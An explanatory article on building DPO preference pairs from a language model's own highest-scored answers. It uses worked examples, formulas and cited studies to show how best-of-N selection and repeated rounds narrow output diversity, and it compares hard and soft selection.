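# Training language models on their highest-rated answers: how it narrows what they say, and ways to keep variety

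## How are preference pairs made from a model's own highest-rated answers?

A large language model writes an answer one piece of text at a time, drawing each piece from the probabilities it assigns to what could come next, so the same question can get different answers. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. All later training is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. This is often followed by preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. The result is an instruct model, the kind used in chat products.

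*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method in which the model writes two answers to each prompt and human labellers mark the better one. In a cheaper method that has since become common, the developer samples several answers from the model, scores them with a program, and trains the model to favour the top-scored answer over a low-scored one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls pairing the highest-scored answer with the lowest "conventional practice". Taking the top-scored answer as the preferred one (top-score selection) determines which of a model's possible answers training will make more frequent, so it affects output diversity, meaning how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ.

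### From a prompt to a training pair

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Take a prompt and sample N answers to it. These form the pool. A setting called temperature controls how far the sampling strays from the most probable text, and developers set it high enough that the answers differ.
2. Give each answer a score. Whatever does the scoring is the evaluator.
3. Mark the highest-scored answer as chosen. Mark the lowest-scored one, or a random lower-scored one, as rejected. The two together make a preference pair.
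4. Do this for thousands or tens of thousands of prompts, and train the model on the pairs.
5. Optionally, go back to the first step with the newly trained model.

Suppose a prompt asks for the opening line of a story set in a lighthouse, N is 4, and the answers score 8.1, 7.9, 7.8 and 4.0. The 8.1 line becomes the chosen answer and the 4.0 line the rejected one. The other two lines are left out of the training data, although the evaluator rated them almost as highly as the chosen one and a gap of 0.2 may be noise. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that training does not raise the probability of a good answer that never appears in the comparisons. The theorem is correct about the direct effect of training, but it is an idealisation, because all answers in a real network share the same parameters and training on one slightly changes the probabilities of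 the others.

The evaluator can be a person, though at this scale it is nearly always a model. A reward model is a network that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer, and it learns to do so from human or AI comparisons. The usual assumption behind it is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

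Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers, and r is the reward. Each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred if the rewards are equal, and an answer whose reward is one point higher has about a 73% chance. The alternative is to prompt an ordinary language model to judge the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a well-known prompt that tells the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the two answers, though whether a judge follows such instructions has to be tested.

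### The training step

Most of the recipes below feed their pairs to direct preference optimization (DPO). It began as a shortcut through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, which first fits a reward model and then adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

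In this expression, π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The reference model is a frozen copy, usually of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' distributions differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model producing the kinds of answers that the reward model scores accurately, and it also preserves variety by stopping the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

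This problem has an exact solution. The best model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r(x,y)/β), then rescaled by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The constant Z(x) is hopeless to compute, because it sums over every possible answer. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model. Let h(y) stand for the logarithm of the ratio π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), which is positive if training has made answer y more probable and negative if it has made it less so. The loss on one preference pair is then

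$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

The chosen answer is y_w (w for winner), the rejected one is y_l, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO minimises the average of ℓ over all the preference pairs. Before training, the model and its reference assign the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. With β = 0.1, a common value, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss only to about 0.626. Training can lower it much further by pushing the two probabilities further apart, and with a smaller β they can move further before the loss levels off. The gradient pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected one's down, with most weight on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

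This formula doesn't include the evaluator's scores. They only determine which answer is chosen and which is rejected, so a pair counts the same whether its scores were close or far apart. The loss also rewards only a shift in probability toward the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, so the rejected answer can remain more likely. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) checked the training pairs after DPO and found that in only about half of them the model gave the chosen answer a higher average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of one) than the rejected answer.

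### Who builds pairs this way, and with what N

The most widely reused data of this kind was made before it became common to sample answers from the model being trained. UltraFeedback is a collection of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from a mixture of language models, rated by GPT-4. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, turned it into pairs by taking the answer with the highest mean score as chosen and drawing the rejected one at random from the other three. They drew at random instead of taking the lowest-scored answer "to encourage diversity" and to make the training problem harder. This varies only the rejected answers, since the chosen one is always the highest rated. The processed set holds 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues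 (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, point out that GPT-4 sometimes gave both answers in a pair the same score, which makes the choice between them arbitrary.

For their instruct models, Meng and colleagues kept the UltraFeedback prompts but replaced the answers with five new ones per prompt, sampled at temperature 0.8 from the model about to be trained. PairRM, an open ranking model, scored the five, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the pair. They did this once, without repeating it on the trained model. Their training method, SimPO, is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token in place of DPO's ratio. Xiao and colleagues made pairs the same way, but with a different reward model, and trained with ordinary DPO. They found that pools much larger than five stopped helping.

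In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model they were training grade its own answers. They sampled four answers per prompt from a fine-tuned Llama 2 70B and prompted the same model to grade each from 0 to 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because the grades fluctuated, they graded every answer three times and took the mean. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and discarded ties. The first round produced 3,964 pairs. The model trained on those pairs then generated and graded the answers for a second round, which produced 6,942 pairs.

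Published recipes for recent full-scale models are scarcer, and Djuhera and colleagues note that most frontier models' developers don't disclose their preference pairs. An exception is *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented models. Its team found that a strong contrast between the two answers was critical, so it departed from the plain recipe and deliberately worsened the rejected answers in its GPT-judged pairs. It also added pairs made without scoring. These follow *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), in which a 3-billion-parameter model writes every chosen answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family writes every rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is usually better. The experiment in that paper used 264,806 such pairs and shows that DPO doesn't require choosing the top-scored answer, though doing so is common practice.

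A model can also be trained on top-scoring answers before any preference pairs are made. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Japanese and English models that went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, without reinforcement learning. For the supervised stage, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored the answers, and only those that received 5 out of 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality stayed in the data. This filtering makes it harder to attribute a later loss of variety to the preference pairs.

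### Why developers do it

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes repeated rounds of self-generated pairs as a way to address the expense of new human preference data. Once an evaluator exists, a developer can produce a hundred thousand pairs for the cost of running two models. Developers need less human data this way, but they still need some. Many reward models were trained on human comparisons, and Yuan and colleagues started from 3,200 human-written examples plus 1,630 grading examples that they had checked against human rankings.

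The other reason to use a model's own answers is that they match what it is likely to write. Training on answers that the current model wrote is called on-policy training. Answers by other systems may be text that the model would almost never produce, and making that text more or less likely changes little of what users see. A model's own answers are ones it can produce, and the bad ones are mistakes it makes in practice. Meng and colleagues regenerated the UltraFeedback answers to reduce the mismatch between the model and its training data.

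Training on these pairs improves results on the measures developers usually look at. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions graded by GPT-4, rose from 9.94% before training on the self-made pairs to 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. However, benchmarks of this type grade one answer per prompt, so a model would lose no points for giving everyone the same excellent story. Changes in variety have to be measured separately.

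### Measuring output diversity

Every measure starts with several answers to one prompt, and they differ in what they count.

The simplest measure of variety is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. Some researchers count short runs of words instead. This measure is easy to compute and understand. Another measure, the compression ratio, is the size of the joined answers divided by their size after a program such as gzip has compressed them. Repetitive text compresses more, so a high ratio means low variety. The ratio reflects stock phrases and sentence templates that a count of single words can miss. Both measures track wording rather than meaning, and both change with the length of the answers.

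Entropy measures how evenly a set is spread over its possible values. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all values, in bits, where p is the frequency of each value. Researchers compute entropy over words, groups of similar answers, or the model's probabilities for the next token, and the results can differ. For example, a model's next-token probabilities can be spread over many words even when all its answers reach the same conclusion.

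Embedding similarity comes closer to measuring meaning. A separate network maps each answer to a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that related texts have nearby embeddings. The measure is the average closeness between pairs of answers. Paraphrases correctly score as similar, but two essays that argue opposite sides of a question often do too, because they share a subject.

NoveltyBench uses distinct_k, the number of meaningfully different answers among k samples. A classifier groups equivalent answers, and the score is the number of groups. Of the five measures, this is the closest to what a user would call variety, but it depends on which answers the classifier treats as equivalent. It also doesn't reflect how evenly the answers are spread across groups. Ten answers score 3 whether they split into groups of 8, 1 and 1 or groups of 4, 3 and 3. None of these measures reflects answer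 quality, and gibberish scores well on most of them.

A small invented case shows how far the measures can disagree. The prompt asks for a present for a friend who likes to cook.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Buy her a kitchen knife. / Chefs always appreciate sharp blades. / Consider quality cutlery for chopping. | Buy her a kitchen knife. / Buy her a pasta machine. / Buy her a cooking class. |
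| Share of unique words | 15 of 15 (1.00) | 9 of 15 (0.60) |
| Entropy over words | 3.91 bits | 2.96 bits |
| Entropy over gift ideas | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |
| distinct_3 | 1 | 3 |

Set A has more varied wording, and a compression-based measure would also rate it as more varied if given more text in the same two styles. But set A contains only one gift idea, while set B contains three. Embedding similarity could favor either set, since all six sentences are about gifts for a cook. A claim that a training method "reduces diversity" therefore means little without a specified measure.

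### Where variety matters

For many requests, narrowing hardly matters. Nitrogen has one boiling point at a given pressure, and a user who asks for it ten times should get the same value each time. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes, which a model should know about but not assert in half of its answers. In these cases, training is meant to concentrate the model's answers. Arithmetic and code with a fixed specification are similar in their results, but different routes to a solution still help when a developer samples many attempts and keeps one that passes a test.

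Stories and brainstorming are the opposite case. Someone who asks for twenty café names wants twenty different names, and thousands of people who ask for a story don't all want the same one, even if each of them would rate it highly. On moral or political questions where reasonable people disagree, the concern is instead that a model may give every user the same view.

Near-copies add very little to synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for training another. The LLM-jp-4 team wrote 2,243 mathematics problems by hand and had gpt-oss-120b attempt 100 variations on each. To keep the variations from being too similar, they raised the temperature to 0.9 and added random hints to the prompts, such as an instruction to change the names of the people in the problem. About 150,000 problems passed the filters.

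Prompts in preference data tend to be requests with a right answer. Djuhera and colleagues labelled the prompts in four open general-purpose and helpfulness datasets by task. Information seeking was the largest category in each, at 49% of UltraFeedback and between 37% and 51% of the others, and mathematics was the second most prominent category. Brainstorming, role play, editing and planning typically made up 2–6% each. A model trained on such pairs therefore learns mostly from prompts where one good answer is enough.

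## Why does preferring the top-scored answer narrow the range of answers?

Selecting the top-scored answer can narrow a model's range of answers in two steps. First, the selection determines which answers the training data marks as chosen. Then DPO uses those choices to change how likely the model is to give each answer. An example with three answers can illustrate both steps.

### Which answers win the pool

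Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, that users value equally. The model writes them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the evaluator scores them 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80. A, B and C can also be kinds of answer, such as three plots for a story, as long as every answer of one kind gets the same score.

The developer samples eight answers independently and keeps the one with the highest score, so C wins whenever it appears. Each draw misses C with probability 0.8, so all eight miss it with probability 0.8⁸, or 16.8%, and C wins the other 83.2% of pools. B wins if the pool has no C and at least one B, which happens in 0.8⁸ − 0.5⁸ = 16.4% of pools. A was the model's most common answer, but it wins only if all eight draws are A, which happens in 0.4% of pools.

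Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove the general rule. The probability that answer y wins a pool of N is

$$\pi^{(N)}(y\mid x) = F(y)^N - F^{-}(y)^N$$

where F(y) is the probability that one fresh answer scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The theorem assumes independent samples, a finite set of possible answers and no tied scores. If answers do tie and the developer breaks ties at random, the tied answers keep their original proportions.

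This formula uses only the order of the scores, so scores of 1, 5 and 100 would produce the same percentages as 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) treats this as an advantage, because reinforcement learning is known to be sensitive to the scale of its rewards and a method based on ranks is not. The disadvantage is that a difference too small to matter counts as much as a large one.

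| N | A wins | B wins | C wins | Distance from the original distribution (nats) | Upper bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 39% | 36% | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 34.7% | 59.0% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 16.4% | 83.2% | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| 16 | under 0.01% | 2.8% | 97.2% | 1.47 | 1.84 |

At N = 8, the entropy over the three answers falls from 1.49 bits to 0.68, while the average score rises only from 0.787 to 0.798. Yet the top-scored answer in a pool of eight wins 86% of the time against one fresh answer from the model, counting ties as half. A benchmark that counts wins would therefore show a large improvement even though the evaluator's scores barely rise. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-N is optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, among methods that sample answers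 and score them, but is suboptimal for expected reward.

The example is extreme in giving every answer of a kind exactly the same score. Real scores vary within a kind. Suppose they scatter around the same three averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. With N = 8, C's share of the winners then rises only from 20% to 28%, and A's share is still 40%. If scores were unrelated to the kind of answer, selection would leave the proportions of the kinds unchanged for any N. One round of selection therefore narrows the kinds of answer only to the extent that the evaluator systematically scores some kinds higher, whether for good reasons or by mistake.

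### How far selection moves the distribution

The last two columns of the table measure distance by KL divergence, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Many papers had stated that the divergence between the best-of-N distribution and the original one equals log N − (N−1)/N. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi^{(N)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big] \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

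At N = 8 the bound is 1.20 nats, and the true value in the example is 1.07. The counterexample to the supposed equality is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with 1 scoring higher. Increasing N can at most move all the probability to 1, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula's error is at most 2N(N−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely single answer. For long answers δ is tiny, because even the most likely exact text is very improbable. If δ is one in a million, the formula is off by at most about 0.0001 nats at N = 8. The formula is therefore nearly right for essays but badly wrong for one-word answers.

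The bound limits how far the distribution can move, but it doesn't measure variety. When scores are unrelated to the kind of answer, selection still favours higher-scored texts within each kind, so the distribution over exact texts moves by about 1.20 nats while the mix of kinds stays the same. The formula for π^(N) is more directly relevant to variety, because it implies that selection can multiply an answer's probability by at most N but has no similar limit on how far it can reduce one. In the example, C becomes 4.2 times as frequent and A becomes 128 times rarer.

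### What happens to the margins in DPO

Supervised fine-tuning on only the winners would ideally produce the 83%, 16% and 0.4% in the table, because a model that fits a set of examples as well as possible reproduces their frequencies. DPO on pairs does not stop at those frequencies.

When the lowest-scored answer is the rejected one, 82.8% of pools in the example produce a pair with C preferred over A, 16.4% produce B over A, and 0.4% produce C over B. The remaining 0.4% contain eight identical answers and produce no pair. A is rejected in nearly every pair, and no pair appears in the reverse order.

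If the scores come from a Bradley–Terry reward model, differences between them are log-odds. A gap of 0.01 then means that C would beat B in 50.25% of comparisons, which is practically a coin toss. The training pair records only that C won, and DPO treats this as a preference of 100%. (Grades from a language model acting as judge are not log-odds, so a developer would first have to calibrate them to make this calculation.)

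The difference between 50.25% and 100% changes where training would end. Suppose answer y₁ beats y₂ with probability p. With h as before, the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability, the average DPO loss on this pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(u) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-u), \qquad u = \beta\,[\,h(y_1) - h(y_2)\,]$$

The slope of this loss with respect to u is σ(u) − p, so the minimum is where σ(u) = p. For p = 50.25%, that is u = 0.01, which with β = 0.1 means the ratio of C's probability to B's has grown by about 11%. For p = 100%, there is no minimum, because σ(u) approaches 1 without reaching it. The ratio would have to grow by a factor of about 10²⁰ for σ(u) to reach even 99%, and the loss would still be falling.

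*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one answer always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal model then gives the losing answer zero probability, whatever the value of β, which sets the penalty for departing from the reference model. This penalty has less effect the closer the preferences are to deterministic. Small samples can cause the same problem, because an answer that people prefer 80% of the time can easily win every one of a few comparisons. More human comparisons would correct this, but more comparisons by an evaluator with fixed scores would not, because it ranks the same two answers the same way every time.

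They also tested this on a case with the same structure as A, B and C. The dataset had three answers and one comparison for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. They trained a minimal model with one adjustable number per answer for 18,000 steps, and repeated each setting with ten random seeds. DPO ended with all the probability on the top answer at every penalty strength they tried. Their alternative loss, IPO, did not, because its target is a fixed, finite change in the log-ratio of the two probabilities. If two answers start out equally likely and one always wins, then with β = 1 the winner's optimal probability is 62% under IPO and 100% under DPO. IPO makes the penalty effective again but doesn't recover the size of the score gap, since its target for a pair is the same whether the scores differed by 0.01 or by 4.

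Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, for data with two answers and one label per prompt, the model that minimises the DPO loss doesn't depend on the reference model, for any positive β. The proof assumes a model that can assign any probabilities and training that reaches the minimum. Real runs use early stopping and often weight decay, which limits the size of the model's parameters. According to Hu and colleagues, such constraints are why models trained with DPO still resemble their reference model, and more so at higher β. The network also shares its parameters across prompts, so if the evaluator prefers plot C on some prompts and plot A on others, the conflicting pairs partly cancel, which acts like a softer label.

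Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this problem because its reward model never fits the labels perfectly. Its scores therefore stay finite, and the penalty still has some effect. A developer who scores a pool of answers with a reward model has these finite scores too, but discards them when reducing the pool to a chosen and a rejected answer.

How much this matters depends on how far apart the scores in the pool are. Pairing the best answer with the worst tends to produce a wide score gap, which makes a label of 100% nearly right. For example, the gap between the two lighthouse lines paired in the previous section, read as log-odds, corresponds to a preference of 98%. The label is misleading when the scores are close together, as they are for A, B and C.

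### What the penalised objective would keep

The objective from which DPO is derived, reward with a KL penalty, does take account of the gaps. As a formula, the optimum described in the previous section is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The proof that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues reproduce is short. Dividing the objective by β and rearranging gives

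$$-\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big] + \log Z(x)$$

The last term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The maximum is therefore at π = π*, and nowhere else. Taking the ratio of two answers removes Z(x):

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

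*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) points out that this optimum and the best-of-N distribution both multiply each answer's original probability by a weight that rises with its score. For best-of-N with many possible answers and no ties, the weight is N·Q^(N−1), where Q is the fraction of newly sampled answers that score lower. This weight cannot exceed N. For the penalised objective, the weight is proportional to exp(r/β), which depends on the size of the gaps between scores and has no such limit. The two distributions generally differ, although *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites a proof that they become equivalent asymptotically.

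The next table shows the results of these formulas for the example, with the scores as rewards. In the soft-label rows, comparison outcomes are assumed to follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, in which case DPO and the penalised objective have the same optimum.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Winners of pools of eight | 0.4% | 16.4% | 83.2% |
| Optimum with soft labels, β = 0.1 | 46.5% | 30.8% | 22.7% |
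| Optimum with soft labels, β = 0.01 | 17.9% | 29.2% | 52.9% |
| Optimum with soft labels, β = 0.001 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Limit of DPO with hard labels, any β | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At β = 0.1, training on the soft labels barely changes the model, while training on hard labels derived from the same scores leads it, in the limit, to give only one answer.

If the evaluator had scored all three answers 0.80, the rewards would cancel out of the ratio and the split would stay at 50, 30 and 20 for every positive β. In theory, penalised training takes probability away from worse answers but keeps equally good ones in their original proportions. Top-score selection also avoids narrowing here if it breaks ties at random, but a reward model that outputs decimals almost never produces a tie.

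When the rewards differ slightly, the result depends on the gap between them divided by β. A gap of 0.01 multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by 1.1 at β = 0.1, by 2.7 at β = 0.01 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.001. C overtakes A once β drops below 0.022. Multiplying all the evaluator's scores by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so it is hard to predict variety from β without knowing how widely the rewards are spread. Hu and colleagues confirmed the effect of a small β in a simulation with three answers and soft labels drawn from true preferences of 60%, 30% and 10%. With β at 0.00001, both DPO and IPO put essentially all the probability on the first answer.

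With no penalty, the objective is expected reward alone, and the best policy is to give only the top-scored answer, however small its lead. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that if several answers tie for the top, every way of dividing the probability among them earns the same reward, so putting it all on one answer is as good as an even split. Chance during training determines which division the model reaches. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the expected-reward objective itself and describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

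### Is the objective designed to collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the penalised objective itself often causes mode collapse, in which a model settles on one or a few kinds of output. Researchers often blame mode collapse instead on imperfect training or on the direction in which they compute the KL divergence. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, even perfect optimisation would usually produce a narrow distribution, because the objective's optimum is narrow under commonly used settings. In their main example, a reward gap of 0.1 with a penalty weight β of 0.001 multiplies the better answer's probability relative to the other's by e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits.

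The mathematical result follows from the ratio formula above, and a simulation with 100 possible outputs matched it. The formula predicted that a group of outputs with higher reward would overtake an initially more common group at β = 0.132, and in the simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10. However, whether the method is "designed to" collapse depends on the choice of β and on what counts as collapse. At a β of 0.1, which is common in DPO, the same reward gap of 0.1 changes the ratio by a factor of only 2.7.

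*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove a seemingly opposite result, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It argues that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum. Both proofs are correct, but they define collapse differently. Under this paper's definition, a model can avoid collapse even if a good answer's probability is so small that no user will ever see it. GX-Chen and colleagues instead require all high-reward answers to have high probability, which is closer to what a user would mean by variety. However, their definition also counts a model as collapsed if a good answer was rare before training and stayed rare. When rewards are equal, this narrowness comes from the reference model, and the objective merely fails to correct it.

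Their experiments on language models only partly fit the theory. In one, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave the same reward for both. All but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty ended up producing a single number, in most cases 1, which the model had favoured from the start. But with equal rewards the optimum keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so a run that ends with only 2s cannot have reached it. Something in the training process must have contributed, such as chance imbalances in the samples that later updates reinforce. When the researchers raised the reward of the rarer number just enough to cancel its lower starting probability, many runs produced both numbers almost equally often, so a better target evidently helps.

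The other experiment is closer to ordinary use. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a reward model, then sampled ten answers to each test prompt. The average number of meaningfully different answers was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterwards, depending on the reinforcement learning method. With standard errors of about 0.25, those differences could be due to chance. Diversity measured by embeddings fell from 0.220 to about 0.193, while a measure based on short runs of words rose. An objective "designed to" collapse therefore produced at most a mild loss of variety in this experiment. The theorem describes the result of unlimited training, whereas this run lasted three passes over 10,000 prompts.

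Equal rewards didn't preserve variety in DPO either. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed format. Correctly formatted descriptions received a reward of 1 and all others received 0. Each DPO pair contained one correct description and one incorrect one, so no correct description was ever marked as worse than another. Yet the trained models repeated the same names, cities and occupations more often, especially when the researchers generated new pairs throughout training. Some narrowing therefore occurs even when the evaluator doesn't rank one good answer above another.

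A likely cause is that a common name appears as the chosen answer in more pairs than a rare one. In a minimal model with one adjustable number per answer, if one name is five times as common as another, plain gradient descent would at first raise its number five times as fast. Its lead would therefore grow even though both names earned the same reward.

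## What happens when the selection is repeated over several rounds?

Some developers repeat the selection and training with the newly trained model. Answers like those selected in the first round then make up more of each pool of candidates, so a small advantage can grow with each round. How fast it grows depends on whether the evaluator always picks the top-scored answer or just picks it somewhat more often than the others.

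### A model of repeated selection

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what such a loop eventually produces. They had image generators in mind. Midjourney, for example, offers a user four images, and the user asks for a larger version of one. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, and later models can train on them. Each round of their mathematical model has three steps.

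1. Draw N samples from the current model.
2. Pick one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward.
3. Train the next model to imitate the picked samples.

For two samples, the second step is the Bradley–Terry formula. It is a soft pick, because a lower-scored sample can still win. For example, a sample with a reward of 0.78 beats one with a reward of 0.80 49.5% of the time. Top-score selection is a hard pick, because the highest-scored sample always wins.

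Let p_t(x) be the probability of answer x after t rounds. If each new model imitates the picks perfectly, the update for large N approaches

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r(x)) divided by the current average of exp(r), so answers above the average gain probability and those below it lose probability. Over t rounds, these factors multiply to exp(t·r(x)), up to a constant. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the resulting distribution is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with β = 1/t. Ten soft rounds therefore have the same effect as one run of penalised training at β = 0.1, and the implied penalty weakens with every further round.

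The average of exp(r) rises in each round. For large N, the update gives the size of the rise directly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

For any N of at least 2, they prove that the average rises each round by at least (N−1)/N times the variance, divided by exp(r\*), where r\* is the highest reward the initial model can reach. The average can never exceed exp(r\*), so the rises have a finite sum. The variances therefore have a finite sum too, so they must approach zero. Improvement stops only when all the remaining answers have the same reward.

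Their main theorem shows that if the initial model gives some probability to answers with the maximum reward r\*, the loop converges to the initial distribution restricted to those answers and rescaled. The update factor depends only on an answer's reward, so answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions. Suppose C in the earlier example were two different answers, C₁ at 15% and C₂ at 5%, both scored 0.80. The limit would then be 75% C₁ and 25% C₂. Only answers exactly tied for the highest score survive, and even an answer that scores 0.01 less disappears. A judge that grades in whole points may leave many answers tied at the top, but a reward model rarely will.

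Tied answers are safe from being lost only if the samples are unlimited. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier result that when a bell curve is repeatedly refitted to a finite number of its own samples, its variance shrinks to zero even without selection. In a real training loop, where samples are finite, chance would slowly thin out the tied answers too.

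### Hard picks and soft picks compared

The table continues the example, with scores of 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80 for A, B and C. The next subsection explains the last two rows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Hard picks from pools of eight, 1 round | 0.4% | 16.4% | 83.2% |
| Hard picks from pools of eight, 2 rounds | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% | over 99.999% |
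| Soft picks from large pools, 2 rounds | 49.3% | 30.2% | 20.5% |
| Soft picks from large pools, 100 rounds | 17.9% | 29.2% | 52.9% |
| Soft picks from large pools, 276 rounds | 0.9% | 8.6% | 90.5% |
| Hard picks, half the data from the initial model, final state | 25.0% | 15.0% | 60.0% |
| Soft picks, half the data from the initial model, final state | 49.6% | 30.1% | 20.3% |

Hard selection compounds quickly because each round raises the cumulative distribution of the scores to the power N, the pool size. Two rounds with pools of eight are equivalent to one round with pools of 64, and three rounds to one with pools of 512. C has a 20% chance of appearing on each original draw, so the probability that it is missing from a pool of 64 is 0.8⁶⁴, less than one in a million.

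Soft selection multiplies the ratio of C to A by exp(0.02) per round, an increase of about 2%. That ratio starts at 0.4, so C would become 99 times as likely as A after about 276 rounds (ln(99/0.4)/0.02), which is more than any developer runs. Over the two or three rounds of a typical experiment, soft selection would barely change the model, while hard selection on the same scores would leave it with one answer.

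How gentle soft selection is, however, depends on the scale of the scores. With scores of 7.8, 7.9 and 8.0, C would need 28 rounds, and with 78, 79 and 80 it would need three. Hard selection gives the same result on all three scales. Soft selection approaches hard selection as the multiplier on the scores grows without limit while N stays fixed.

Variation in ratings within each kind of answer slows the narrowing caused by keeping only the top-rated answer. With the standard deviation of 0.05 used earlier, two rounds of picking the best of eight would leave A, B and C with about a third of the answers each, a more even split than the initial one. The texts within each kind would still become much less varied, because two such rounds amount to picking the best of 64.

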